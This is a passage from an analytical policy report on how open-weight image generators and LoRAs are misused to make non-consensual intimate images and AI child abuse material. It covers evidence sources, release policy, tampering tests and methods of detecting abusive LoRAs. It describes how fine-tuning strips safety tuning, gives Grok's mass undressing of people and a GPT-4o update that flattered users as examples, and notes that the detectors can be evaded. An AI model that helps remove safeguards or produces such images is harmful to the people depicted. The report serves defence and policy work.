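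Four requesters said the person was themselves or their spouse, one of them only after other users questioned the request. Neither Civitai nor the LoRA's creator had any way to check.

The average payment was $6.00 for an NSFW request and $5.30 for other requests, although some users arranged extra payments privately. Customers who lack the skill to fulfill a request themselves can therefore pay someone else only a few dollars to do it.

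Few people go to the trouble of commissioning a LoRA. Civitai had at least 12 million visitors a month by late 2024 but received only about 72 paid requests a week. Bouchaud and Semenzin's unknown Spaces logged 1,081 requests in one week. The two services are too different for an exact comparison, but free, instant editing clearly attracts people who would never commission a LoRA.

By contrast, *It Takes a Forum* found that 75% of requests for resources on 4chan were for tools that would let people generate images themselves. The most influential posters shared LoRAs 797 times and complete models 539 times.

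### Why people make sexual images and LoRAs

The makers of these tools have varied motives, and most who have spoken to researchers describe lawful ones. For *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation*, Mink, Qin and Redmiles (2026) interviewed 28 people who make sexual content with AI. Of the 22 who made images, 16 had built their own set-up from parts such as open models and LoRAs.

Some users wanted pictures that suited an unusual taste and were hard to find elsewhere. Others needed a character to look the same from one picture to the next, which is a common reason to train a LoRA. A disabled artist who had depended on volunteers could now make work about sexuality and disability without help. Several people used AI to explore their gender or sexual orientation. Some valued running a model at home because nobody else could see what they made. Money, technical skills and friendship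 were also motives. One person who wanted to train a model on their own character joined several online communities and found the most talented people in the ones for sexual content.

The technical challenge itself attracted one man, who said that he enjoyed "trying to make something that someone else has had trouble making". Better safety tuning might make a model more interesting to someone like him. He was one of three interviewees who disclosed making NCII.

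The researchers had recruited mainly from communities that ban NCII, and none of the three participants who made it had mentioned it in the screening survey. Their presence shows that people who make NCII can learn alongside people who don't. Three out of 28 isn't an estimate of how common this is, because the sample was small and other participants may not have disclosed it. A moderator of one large community said that some newcomers know nothing about AI and come to learn how to make pornography with it. An opportunistic misuser who arrives this way could learn the skills of a determined one.

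Refusals can lead people to these communities. One interviewee, a writer, became annoyed with ChatGPT's filters while working on stories and poems and went looking for others who used AI for adult content. This is a single case involving a text model, but refusals by image generators could have the same effect. A model that refuses all nudity gives artists and other adults a lawful reason to find an altered one and to learn where people share them.

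Tuning with a narrower aim would drive away fewer of these users. Most of the image-makers whom Mink and colleagues interviewed worked with invented people or cartoon characters, so a model that refused only to undress the person in an uploaded photograph would rarely refuse their requests. It would also refuse the most common kind of request in the AI Forensics log. It would still block some lawful uses, because a photograph doesn't show whether the person in it has consented. For example, two of the interviewees were sex workers who wanted AI to make pictures of themselves.

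## How much known misuse involves open models

Investigators can rarely tell from an abusive image which model made it. Most of what they know about offenders' tools comes from online conversations, companies' reports about their own users, and the few cases that reach court. Each of these sources gives a different impression of how much open models contribute.

### What offenders tell each other

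The strongest statement comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity with legal permission to search for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and get it removed. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open models "the tool of choice for offenders generating AI CSAM".

IWF's analysts read the dark-web forums where offenders trade images and advice. Members warn each other against hosted tools such as xAI's Grok Imagine, because the company could keep records and identify them. Some forums ban anyone who tries to use such tools. These bans are good evidence that the forums' regulars prefer to avoid hosted tools, but they also suggest that enough members were using them to make a rule worthwhile.

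These people are determined misusers who have joined a hidden forum, care about anonymity, and can ask experienced members for help. Offenders outside such forums may use quite different tools.

In 2025, IWF assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. In October, IWF (2026) announced that it had found more still images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the figures as 6,310 and 4,512. The 40% compares six months with twelve. The monthly average rose from 376 to about 1,050, a 2.8-fold increase.

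None of these counts separates open models from closed ones. Analysts record an item as AI-generated only if its source or metadata indicates this, so they probably log some AI images as photographs. The metadata sometimes lists the model, the software and any LoRAs, which people use mostly with open models. Pictures from a home set-up may therefore be easier to recognise as AI-generated, which would make open models look more common than they are. But offenders can strip the metadata, and much of what they make at home stays on their computers or in encrypted chats that IWF can't see.

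The IWF could publish how many of its files have metadata that names an open model. That would measure part of the problem, though it would miss offenders who remove the metadata.

The annual totals also depend on a fairly small number of reports. IWF received 491 reports containing realistic AI CSAM in 2025, up from 193 in 2024, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). If those reports account for all 8,029 items, the average report contained about 16, and a single large collection could noticeably change a year's total. The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) puts confirmed reports of all kinds that year at 312,030, so fewer than one in 600 involved realistic AI material.

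### More than 500 models

*A Core Demographic of People Who Love AI* (Tangermann, 2026) cites an estimate from an October 2026 Bloomberg feature on the use of open models for AI CSAM. Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn estimates that offenders now use more than 500 open models for this purpose, up from fewer than a dozen two years earlier.

It isn't clear what Portnoff's estimate counts as a model. In 2024, the IWF described one offender who shared links to fine-tuned models of 128 victims, more than ten times Portnoff's total for about the same time. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 models on a single forum. Portnoff is therefore probably not counting every LoRA. The estimate may cover only base models and widely used checkpoints, or only models that Thorn has confirmed.

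The increase could be partly because developers and hobbyists have released many more models since 2024, which would give even an unchanged group of offenders more to try. Thorn may also have become better at tracking the models offenders use. A count of models also doesn't measure how many images people make.

The estimate is more informative about substitution, since it suggests that offenders have many alternatives to any newly tuned model. In *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) call the arrival of open diffusion models in 2021–2022 a "significant step-change" that let more people misuse the technology.

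Journalists at the Brazilian news site Núcleo looked at which programs offenders name in forum posts. In a version of their investigation published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, FLUX came up most often, and Stable Diffusion was also among the most frequently mentioned. Cui and colleagues likewise found that people who share sexual models on 4chan use FLUX heavily. But mentions are a poor substitute for a count of images, since people tend to post about a tool when it is new or when they need help with it, and have little reason to mention an old checkpoint they have used for years.

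### What the American totals count

In the United States, technology companies report suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page lists 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Many people have read these figures as a count of AI-generated abuse images. Tangermann, for example, describes the 1.5 million as instances of AI-generated CSAM and mentions them right after Portnoff's estimate, as though open models had produced them.

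Most of NCMEC's generative AI reports concern something other than a model producing abusive pictures. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that the reporting form has a single "Generative AI" checkbox. A company may tick it because its model produced an abusive picture, a user typed a request for one, a user uploaded an old photograph of abuse along with a prompt, or the company found such a photograph in its training data.

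Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, or 78%, but told Bloomberg that none of them involved AI-generated material. It had compared its training data with a database of known abuse images and reported the matches. About 99.97% of its reports came from scanning training data it did not own, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Amazon deliberately set a low matching threshold, which it said produced "a high percentage of false positives", so many of the reports may not have involved abuse images.

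The largest part of the supposed surge in AI CSAM was a by-product of Amazon filtering data to try to keep abuse images out of its models.

NCMEC has since published a breakdown for the whole of 2025. The last column below leaves out Amazon's reports.

| What the report concerned | Reports (at least) | Share without Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services, with no information police could act on | 1,100,000 | |
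| Abuse images in other companies' training data | 12,000 | 4% |
| Users generating or possessing AI CSAM | 7,000 | 2% |
| Users trying to generate it with an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000 | 9% |
| Users applying AI to an abuse file without a text prompt | 145,000 | 44% |
| Other exploitation, such as abusive chats | 3,000 | 1% |
| Some connection with AI, but unclear what | 133,000 | 40% |

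NCMEC rounds these figures down, which is probably why they add up to 1.43 million. Only 7,000 reports, about 0.5% of the total, clearly concern AI CSAM that somebody had generated or possessed. Some of the 133,000 unclear reports may also concern such material.

NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while the companies submitting material marked only about 11,000. The companies' labels are therefore a bad guide to how much AI-generated material they submit.

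Reports increased even without those from Amazon's training data. Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If all of those had the AI box ticked, the other companies and the public sent about 36,000 such reports that year, compared with at least 330,000 in 2025. Some of this ninefold rise may reflect more misuse, and some may reflect companies that started scanning or gained users.

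A better form would not solve the main problem with measuring misuse of open models, which is that companies can report only what happens on their own services. An image that somebody makes at home with an open model reaches NCMEC only if it later turns up on a platform that scans for it or a member of the public reports it. The CyberTipline is therefore much better at detecting people who use hosted tools than people who use open models.

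The 175,000 reports in the fourth and fifth rows show that many people try hosted AI tools on abuse files, despite the advice on dark-web forums, and many of these attempts are evidently detected. One person can generate many reports, and the totals don't show how many attempts produced a picture. But someone who read only IWF's account of the forums would expect such attempts to be rare.

### Grok

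Grok, a closed model, produced the largest known burst of AI-generated intimate images, about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days by CCDH's estimate. Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that it was set off in late December 2025, when Elon Musk shared a picture Grok had made of an undressed woman superimposed on a rocket. Users requested about 311,000 images from Grok in the week before the post and 4.4 million in the week after.

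The 4.4 million figure covers images of every kind, while CCDH estimated the number of sexualised images by judging a sample and scaling the result up to the full 11 days. The two figures also cover different periods, so dividing one by the other does not give the sexualised share. AI Forensics separately found that undressing people without their consent was the most common use of Grok. CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is the least certain figure, because it relies on guesses about age and on a small part of the sample, with children appearing in fewer than 1% of the sexualised images.

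Researchers could make these estimates because Grok posted its pictures publicly in replies on X. Nobody can take a similar sample of the pictures people make on their own computers.

"Sexualised" is also a broader term than "illegal". The IWF's analysts came across 16 pictures in January 2026 that an offender had posted on the dark web and supposedly made with Grok Imagine. Three were criminal under British law, all in the least severe of its three categories, and the analysts considered eight others exploitative. If the same proportion of CCDH's 23,000 images were illegal, there would be about 4,300, more than half the number of AI items IWF found in all of 2025. One offender's selection can't establish that proportion, and IWF could not verify that the images came from Grok, but the calculation gives a sense of how much illegal material a popular hosted tool could produce in less than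 two weeks.

Other closed models have also been misused, usually less severely. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* cites *Wired* reporting that people used ChatGPT and Gemini to edit photographs of clothed women to show them in bikinis.

### Nudify services

A nudify service is harder to classify as open or closed. The operator may be running an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, or paying another company to process customers' pictures.

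Traffic figures suggest that nudify apps are a large business. OECD's *YouTube and X Drive Millions to AI Nudify Apps, Enabling Deepfake Abuse* summarises a report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies online harms. According to the report, YouTube and X sent more than 5.7 million users to nudify apps between December 2025 and March 2026. The figure excludes users who arrived from a search engine, an app store or a friend's link. It also doesn't measure how many users made pictures, or how many they each made.

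There is little evidence about which models these services use. One of the first, DeepNude, had more than 95,000 active users in 2019, three years before Stable Diffusion was released. Qiwei and colleagues trace it to Pix2Pix, an image-to-image method from published research. They also cite studies that found many deepfake apps are little more than wrappers around open research code. Users of one large deepfake forum shared tools whose code pages cited 43 academic papers. Global Initiative's *Abuse at scale* says offenders can build nudify tools from open-source models.

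Open models therefore probably power many nudify services, but nobody has published what share of services use them. "Open research code" includes old face-swapping programs unrelated to FLUX or Stable Diffusion, which safety tuning of a new image generator wouldn't affect. Operators have a reason to choose open models, because they pay only for computing and no supplier can cut them off. That doesn't show that they do use them, and operators seldom disclose what they run. Police or regulators who seized a service's servers could identify the models it used.

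If most of these services do run altered open models, a few hundred operators could be responsible for most misuse of open models, and their customers would not appear in download counts.

### From requests to home-made images

Some people who used to ask others for fake nudes seem to be learning to make their own. In May 2026, 4chan closed a board where users requested them. The main platform rules of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, an American law against sharing intimate images without consent, took effect the same month. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* describes what happened next on the site's technology board.

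Open Measures, which makes software for tracking harmful content online, worked with the American Sunlight Project to search the board for 41 terms connected with AI image generation. They found more than 36,000 matching posts between 20 May and 8 September, or about 320 a day. Daily posts increased in late June and jumped in early August. Users shared dozens of guides, which mostly contained links to commercial and open-source tools, instructions for running them offline, and collections of LoRAs. The guides seldom mentioned fake nudes of real people, but people who wanted to make them often joined the discussion.

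The 36,000 posts include plenty of harmless talk about image generation, and Open Measures attributes only part of the increase to people interested in sexual images. New models may have prompted some of it. Still, an increase makes sense, because a law against sharing gives people a reason to make pictures privately, and an open model lets them do so without an account or anyone else seeing. If this continues, open models could account for more NCII while investigators see less of it.

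### Court cases

Police who examine an offender's computer can find out which software made an image. In 2024, a British court convicted Hugh Nelson of creating indecent images of children. According to the detective who led the investigation, Nelson used Daz 3D, a program with an AI function for making computer-generated figures. He turned ordinary photographs of real children into abuse images, selling some and giving others away.

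Nelson did not rely on a hosted chatbot with weak filters, and the police account doesn't mention an open-weight image generator. Safety tuning of FLUX or Stable Diffusion would probably have made no difference in this case.

NBC News reviewed a larger set of American cases and found that creators of AI CSAM used "a constellation of apps and platforms". More than half of the cases were still open, and every closed case had ended in a guilty verdict.

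Even a complete list of convictions would misrepresent which tools offenders use, because police are more likely to catch someone who sells images, shares them or uses a service that reports its customers. Someone who runs an open model at home and keeps the images private may never come to their attention. Police could reduce this bias by recording the software used whenever they seize a computer for another reason, such as possession of older abuse images, and find AI images on it.

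### Estimating the share

The sources disagree partly because each detects some tools more easily than others. Suppose that people make a share p of all abusive AI images with open models. A source of evidence detects each of those images with probability a, and each image from a closed model with probability b. The share of open-model images that it finds is then

pa / [pa + (1 − p)b]

Suppose, using invented figures, that open models produce 50% of misuse images. If investigators on dark-web forums detected 10% of the images from open models and 1% of the rest, open models would account for 91% of the images they found. If a company-based reporting system had the reverse detection rates, the figure would be 9%. Both would have correctly counted the images they detected, and averaging their results would help only if the two biases cancelled out.

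The best-supported conclusion about AI CSAM is that open models probably account for most of what dedicated offenders make and share on dark-web forums. IWF's observations, the forums' own rules and the Núcleo investigation all support this, but the evidence doesn't justify a more precise figure than "most".

The answer could be different for AI CSAM as a whole, especially if we count victims instead of images. IWF cites a study by UNICEF, INTERPOL and the child-protection network ECPAT, which found that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. That is about 150 times the number of AI items that IWF found in 2025. NCMEC has identified more than 275 direct victims of AI CSAM from 2024 and 2025, and says that in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life. A classmate or relative seems more likely to use a nudify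 app than to install an open model, so how many of these children count as victims of open models depends on which models the apps run.

For NCII, even a rough range is too wide to be useful. We can try adding Grok's images to those made by the visitors YouTube and X sent to nudify apps, who averaged about 47,000 a day. But we don't know how many pictures each visitor made or how many of the services used open models. The table shows what share of the pictures from these two sources would come from open models. The column for the week before Musk's post treats all 311,000 of Grok's images as NCII, so its shares are minimums.

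| Assumptions about nudify apps | Week before Musk's post | The 11 days CCDH studied |
|---|---|---|
| One picture per visitor, a quarter of them from open models | 13% | 4% |
| Ten pictures per visitor, all from open models | 91% | 63% |

Neither set of assumptions is absurd, but they give open models a share of anywhere from 4% to 91%. The share also varies widely from week to week, because one company's decision added millions of images. The table leaves out everyone who runs a model at home and nudify customers who arrived some other way. Including them could raise the share of open models further.

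The available numbers also can't be added together. IWF counts files it has found, NCMEC counts reports, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue counts visitors, and Portnoff counts models. Only CCDH estimates how many images people made, and only for one service over 11 days. Researchers would need a representative sample of images to get a reliable percentage, but most people who make these images have good reason to hide them.

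A single figure for AI CSAM and NCII combined would be even less informative. CCDH estimated that there were about 130 sexualised images of adults for every one of a child. If that ratio is at all typical, the tools people use against children would barely affect the combined percentage.

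## What the evidence implies for release policy

A developer deciding how to release a new image generator doesn't know what share of misuse involves open models. This matters less than it might seem, because each available measure affects only some people, and there is better evidence about which people it affects.

| Measure | Ordinary users and deployers | Opportunistic misusers | Determined misusers |
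|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning before release | Get a safer starting point | Meet a refusal, but may find another tool that complies | Lose little once someone shares an altered copy |
| Data filtering | Get a smaller improvement than tuning seems to give | Have a few more failed attempts | Have to supply the missing pictures or use another base model |
| Hosted access before open release | Wait longer for the weights, but get a model with fewer faults | Face filters and bans during the trial | Have to wait |
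| Withholding the weights | Lose private, offline and fully customised use | Face whatever filters the operator runs | Keep using existing open models |
| Filters on by default in hosting software | Get protection without doing any work | Have plain requests blocked on most sites | Run the model at home without the filter |
| Hub moderation | See fewer harmful models in ordinary searches | Have to look harder | Often find a copy elsewhere |
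| Laws against tools | Get clearer duties | Find fewer openly advertised apps | Risk prosecution, mainly if they sell or share |

The developer controls only the first four measures. Deployers, hubs and governments control the rest, including those most likely to stop casual misuse.

### The case for open release

Publishing a well-tuned model can make the supply of open models safer overall, because deployers will build on some open model whatever any one company does. In most of *InGuard*'s tests with sexual prompts, FLUX.2 [klein] was safer than its open rivals. If Black Forest Labs had kept FLUX.2 closed, some of its deployers would now be using a model with much weaker default safeguards, and determined misusers would still have hundreds of other models.

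Open weights also have benefits that a hosted service can't fully match. People can make pictures without showing a company their prompts, which mattered to several artists Mink and colleagues interviewed. A business can keep a copy that no supplier can withdraw. Lu and colleagues needed the weights to search for supposedly erased concepts, and Kim and colleagues needed them to discover that training on Pokémon pictures weakens safety tuning. Casper and colleagues warn that keeping some models closed could hold back open science or concentrate a great deal of power.

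Closed models aren't necessarily safer in practice either, as Grok showed. Its owner could have blocked the requests.

### The case for restraint

The owner of a closed model can correct a mistake after release. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI couldn't have done the same with its open model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. An open image generator that turned out to be unusually good at undressing people in images would stay available permanently, and every later developer could point to it as a reason to skip safety tuning.

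The people who are harmed also get few of the benefits. A woman whose colleague makes a fake nude of her hasn't agreed to that risk in return for cheaper illustrations. Most ordinary users would lose little if the weights stayed private, because a hosted service can make the pictures they want. Even customisation doesn't always require access to the weights, since a company can train LoRAs for its customers on its own servers.

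Both arguments are sound, and which one matters more depends on the model. A small text-to-image model that is no better than existing ones adds little risk, even if someone strips out its safeguards. The case for restraint is much stronger for the first editing model that can make a convincing fake nude from one photograph on an ordinary phone. When a developer can't tell which kind it has, waiting is safer because it can't recall the weights once it has published them.

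### Tampering tests

A tampering test measures what a model does after someone has tried to undo its safeguards. Casper and colleagues want developers to run such tests before release and to try many kinds of change, including further training, merging with other models and compression. A safeguard that withstands one of these changes may fail against another.

Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten popular families of language models and six families of image and video generators. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, described tampering tests, and none of the documents mentioned staged release. Among the image and video generators, only the documents for FLUX and Wan mentioned filtering data for safety, in one to three sentences each. Companies may do more than they document. The FLUX document predates FLUX.2, but Black Forest Labs' later account of FLUX.2 has no tampering results either.

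The results would probably be discouraging. Developers of resistant training methods, mostly for language models, often report that their safeguards withstand hostile training on thousands of examples. When other teams attack the same kinds of safeguard, even the best last only several hundred training steps. Casper and colleagues add that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that nobody yet knows whether developers can build in enough resistance to matter.

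A test that every model fails would still be useful, because it shows which version of the model the developer should judge. If a hobbyist can undo the tuning in an evening, the model's marginal risk depends on what it can do without the tuning. The developer should then compare the tampered version with the altered models already in circulation. If it is no better at making abusive images, releasing the model adds little for determined misusers. If it is clearly better, a low attack success rate for the released version does not offset the added risk, and the developer has to consider removing the dangerous ability or withholding the weights.

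Tampering tests could also show whether data filtering makes image generators harder to alter. In language models, removing a whole field of science from the training data seems to give lasting protection, but filtering out simpler tendencies such as toxicity doesn't. Nudity looks more like toxicity, because the missing pictures are much easier to collect than the training data for a field of science.

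Developers could game a fixed test by hardening a model only against the listed attacks. Outside testers should therefore choose some of the attacks and keep them secret until the model is final.

### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer gives access to a few people, or through a hosted service, before it publishes the weights. The main advantage over laboratory testing is the number of requests. Suppose that a fault appears once in every 100,000 requests. Cinder used about 3,800 prompts, and the chance of meeting such a fault at least once in that many attempts is

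1 − (1 − 0.00001)³⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 4%

With a million requests, the chance that the fault appears is over 99.99%. Somebody also has to notice it, so the developer must check outputs during the trial, not just count complaints.

A hosted trial would attract many opportunistic misusers, as AI Forensics' Spaces did. It would reveal much less about people who alter models, because regulars on dark-web forums warn each other not to use hosted tools, and visitors can't attach their own LoRAs to a model they don't have.

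Developers could learn more by letting people fine-tune the hosted model. Casper and colleagues expect that a developer using such a service as a trial wouldn't want to restrict the training data, because restrictions would hide how people intend to misuse the model. Without restrictions, though, an image generator would be trained on photographs of actual victims, which is hard to accept. The developer can record attempts to upload such material without training the model on it.

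More elaborate forms of partial release are not yet practical. A developer could put some of a model's layers on the user's computer and the rest on a server, but with a diffusion model the two machines would have to exchange data at every denoising step. A developer could also publish an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted, but existing systems of this kind can handle only tens of millions of parameters, and the smallest FLUX.2 model has 4 billion.

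Before a trial starts, the developer also needs to decide what result would keep the weights private. Otherwise, the trial may only delay a release the developer has already decided on.

### What a release report should contain

Black Forest Labs reported its attack success rates only relative to the worst model's. A useful report would give absolute rates and the number of attempts, broken down by type of content (NCII or AI CSAM) and type of input (text prompts or uploaded photographs).

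The number of attempts matters most when the result looks perfect. If none of n independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate r could still be as high as the value that solves

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

which is about 3/n. No successes in 300 attempts therefore leaves room for a rate of 1%, or 10,000 abusive pictures in a million requests like the ones tested.

The report should also cover the model after other people have modified it, and compare it with models that are already available. A small table could hold these results. The figures here are invented and show how often a model undresses the person in an uploaded photograph.

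| Condition | New model | Developer's previous model | Best altered model in circulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 2% | 15% | 90% |
| After fine-tuning on harmless pictures (average of ten LoRAs) | 9% | 22% | |
| Same, worst of the ten | 30% | 41% | |
| After one day of deliberate retraining | 88% | 85% | |

Deployers who use the model unchanged would learn that it is much safer than the last one. Those who plan to add a house style would learn that an average LoRA raises the rate more than fourfold and that some do far worse, so each new checkpoint needs its own test. Regulators would learn that the tuning doesn't survive a determined attack, but that the retrained model does no better than one already in circulation. A success rate doesn't measure realism, so testers should rate that too.

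The report would be complete if it also measured how often harmless prompts produce unwanted nudity, how much tuning reduces prompt-following, and how much effort the retraining took. It needn't name the altered model in the last column, since that would only advertise it. Testers can use AI-generated pictures of adults throughout, and harmless stand-ins for anything the law forbids them to make.

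### Hubs and their defaults

Hugging Face could reach many of the people whom developers' tuning misses. Only 3% of the Spaces in AI Forensics' audit checked their outputs, so a visitor who tried two of them at random would find checks on both about 0.1% of the time. Suppose the hosting software came with a filter, 80% of owners left it on, and it blocked the same 90% of abusive requests wherever it was on. A visitor who tried the same abusive request on two Spaces would then have a 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 58%, chance of being refused by both. The 80% and 90% are invented, but they show why a default filter might stop many casual visitors even if owners can switch it off.

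Officials in France and the United States responded to AI Forensics' findings. France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred them to the European Commission, the media regulator and the police's reporting service for illegal online content (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA capables de créer*). In the United States, Senator Margaret Hassan of the Joint Economic Committee (2026) wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive on 30 July, asking, among other things, how many Spaces the company had found that could make NCII and how many it had removed.

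Her letter also says that Hugging Face, in comments to *Wired*, acknowledged a "gap" in some image-editing toolmakers' use of safeguards and said it was working on the problem. The company said it wasn't technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. Hassan asked for answers by 20 August, and Hugging Face doesn't appear to have published any.

The company may be right that it can't cover every Space, because Spaces run code that their owners wrote. But it could still make a difference by putting a filter into the templates that owners start from, testing the most popular Spaces automatically, and no longer recommending those that fail.

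Hugging Face's record on stored models gives some reason for doubt. In July 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* described how the company removed only some of the models that journalists had reported to it and left the most prolific uploaders' accounts open. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found similar problems with models that could help with cyberattacks, and pointed out that enforcement now also matters to Nvidia, which has bought the company. Nvidia gives users of its copy of FLUX.2 [klein] advice on filters and monitoring, which it could now apply to the Spaces.

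Voluntary commitments have not filled the gap. Thorn and All Tech Is Human drew up principles for developing, deploying and maintaining generative AI without enabling child abuse, including one on hosting models responsibly. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) lists 11 companies that had committed to them and agreed to report their progress: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Invoke, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. The list omits Hugging Face, the biggest hub, and Black Forest Labs, Alibaba and Tencent, which make the leading open image generators of 2026.

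The companies report on themselves and Thorn doesn't audit their reports, but some of the detail is useful. Metaphysic, which makes effects for film studios, reports about 95% accuracy for its sexual-content detector and worse results for age-estimation tools. Mistral reports removing all nudity from its image data, but it has no image generator of its own and relies on Black Forest Labs, which has made no such commitment to Thorn.

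### Screening LoRAs without making pictures

A hub that wants to remove LoRAs made for AI CSAM can't test them by running them, because generating the images is illegal in many countries. Descriptions and tags are unreliable because uploaders write them. Two research teams have therefore tried to infer what a LoRA does from its weights.

The UK AI Security Institute's method starts from the idea that a LoRA has to learn when to act and what to add. In the simplest case, its change to a weight matrix is

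ΔW = γwaᵀ

where a is the cue that activates the LoRA, w is the direction it adds to the model's internal signal, and γ is its strength. Take w = (0.6, 0.8), a = (1, 0) and γ = 5. ΔW then has rows (3, 0) and (4, 0). It turns the input (2, 7) into (6, 8), which is w multiplied by 10, and any other input into some multiple of w. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, recovers the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the matrix alone. If the uploader doubles γ or picks another trigger word, the direction stays the same.

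Real LoRAs contain several such directions in each layer. Africa and colleagues keep only the strongest one in each layer, called the leading left singular vector, and join these vectors into one list. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, this gives 12,480 numbers per LoRA. They then train a simple classifier to predict a LoRA's subject from its list.

The team used age as a harmless stand-in for abuse. It trained 300 LoRAs on AI-generated faces of children, youths and adults. The classifier told the three groups apart with an AUROC of 0.993. AUROC is the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a random member of the target group than to a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier made no confident mistakes on 627 LoRAs of birds, landscapes and other unrelated subjects.

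Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, run the model but stop short of making a picture. Their method, Gaussian probing, feeds random noise into the model with the LoRA attached and no prompt, then records the activity of some inner layers at each denoising step. The result is an average,

Φ = (1/m) Σⱼ H(νⱼ)

where νⱼ is one sample of noise, H(νⱼ) is the recorded activity averaged over the denoising steps, and m is the number of samples. A classifier learns from Φ, and the program never decodes an image.

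| | Singular directions (Africa and colleagues) | Gaussian probing (Suriyakumar and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | The LoRA file and ordinary arithmetic | The base model, the LoRA and usually a graphics card |
| AUROC for age | 0.993 | 0.967 |
| AUROC for seven kinds of subject | 0.976 | 0.986 |
| Real CSAM LoRAs tested | None | 126, all detected |

The AUROC figures come from the Institute, which ran both methods on its own LoRAs. For Gaussian probing, it recorded activity from only one part of the model, whereas Suriyakumar and colleagues needed several layers to get the best results, so the comparison may be slightly unfair to Gaussian probing. Combining the methods raised the AUROC for the seven subjects to between 0.993 and 0.995. A hub could run the faster method on every upload and save the slower one for doubtful files.

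The Institute's results don't show that its method can find harmful files. An age detector would also flag a LoRA trained on family photographs, so a hub would have to detect sexual content too. Nobody has tested that combination on abusive LoRAs. In mixtures of adult and child pictures, the child score passed the halfway point only when about 55% of the pictures showed children. The team also found two moderately effective ways to evade the method and has kept the details private.

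Suriyakumar and colleagues, who include researchers at Thorn, tested 18 real CSAM LoRAs for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for FLUX.1, with help from organisations authorised to hold them. Detecting all 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is encouraging, but a method that misses 15% of such files would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 18. The harmful files also came from different sources than the harmless ones, which the team took from Civitai, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise the source. In the team's controlled tests on SDXL, it picked up differences between datasets as well as between kinds of content. The researchers warn against reading the results as near-perfect detection in real use.

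False alarms would be a practical problem. The method wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of harmless LoRAs for the two Stable Diffusion models and 4.21% for FLUX.1. Suppose, for illustration, that a hub receives 100,000 new LoRAs, 100 of them made for AI CSAM. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the hub would flag about 1,100 files, and 9% of them would be harmful. At 4.21%, it would flag about 4,300, and only 2% would be harmful. Human reviewers could manage a list of that size by looking at each uploader's history and other files, but the flags would be a poor basis for automatic bans or police reports.

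Neither method addresses a user who combines two LoRAs that are harmless separately. Neither team tested LoRAs for non-consensual intimate imagery, which are harder to identify in principle because it may be possible to tell from the weights that a LoRA depicts a particular woman, but not whether she agreed to it.

### Laws on tools and laws on acts

The European Union now regulates the tools directly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two bans to the AI Act, one on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent and one on systems that make CSAM. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

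A provider may not put a system on the market if making such material is its purpose. The ban also covers a general-purpose system if two things are true:

- Such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification".
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against it.

People who use a system break the rule only if they use it to make the banned material, so an accidental nude doesn't count.

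This makes default safety a legal matter. The Regulation's introductory notes list data cleaning and refusal training among the possible safeguards, along with filters and ways to report abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The standard should therefore rise as the best developers improve. If one company shows that tuning can remove 98% of successful attacks, its competitors will find it harder to defend much weaker tuning. That could help, because one model's refusals achieve little if users can switch to another model that complies.

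The Regulation is less clear about what happens after release. Retraining a model sounds like a significant technical modification, but a court might think differently about loading a ready-made LoRA, which takes a few clicks. The notes say that a provider's duty to correct misuse depends on what is reasonable for the system, including whether the release was open-source. This suggests that lawmakers didn't mean to exempt open models but don't expect a developer to recall copies it can't reach. An unfiltered Space that undresses people on request looks like a much easier case.

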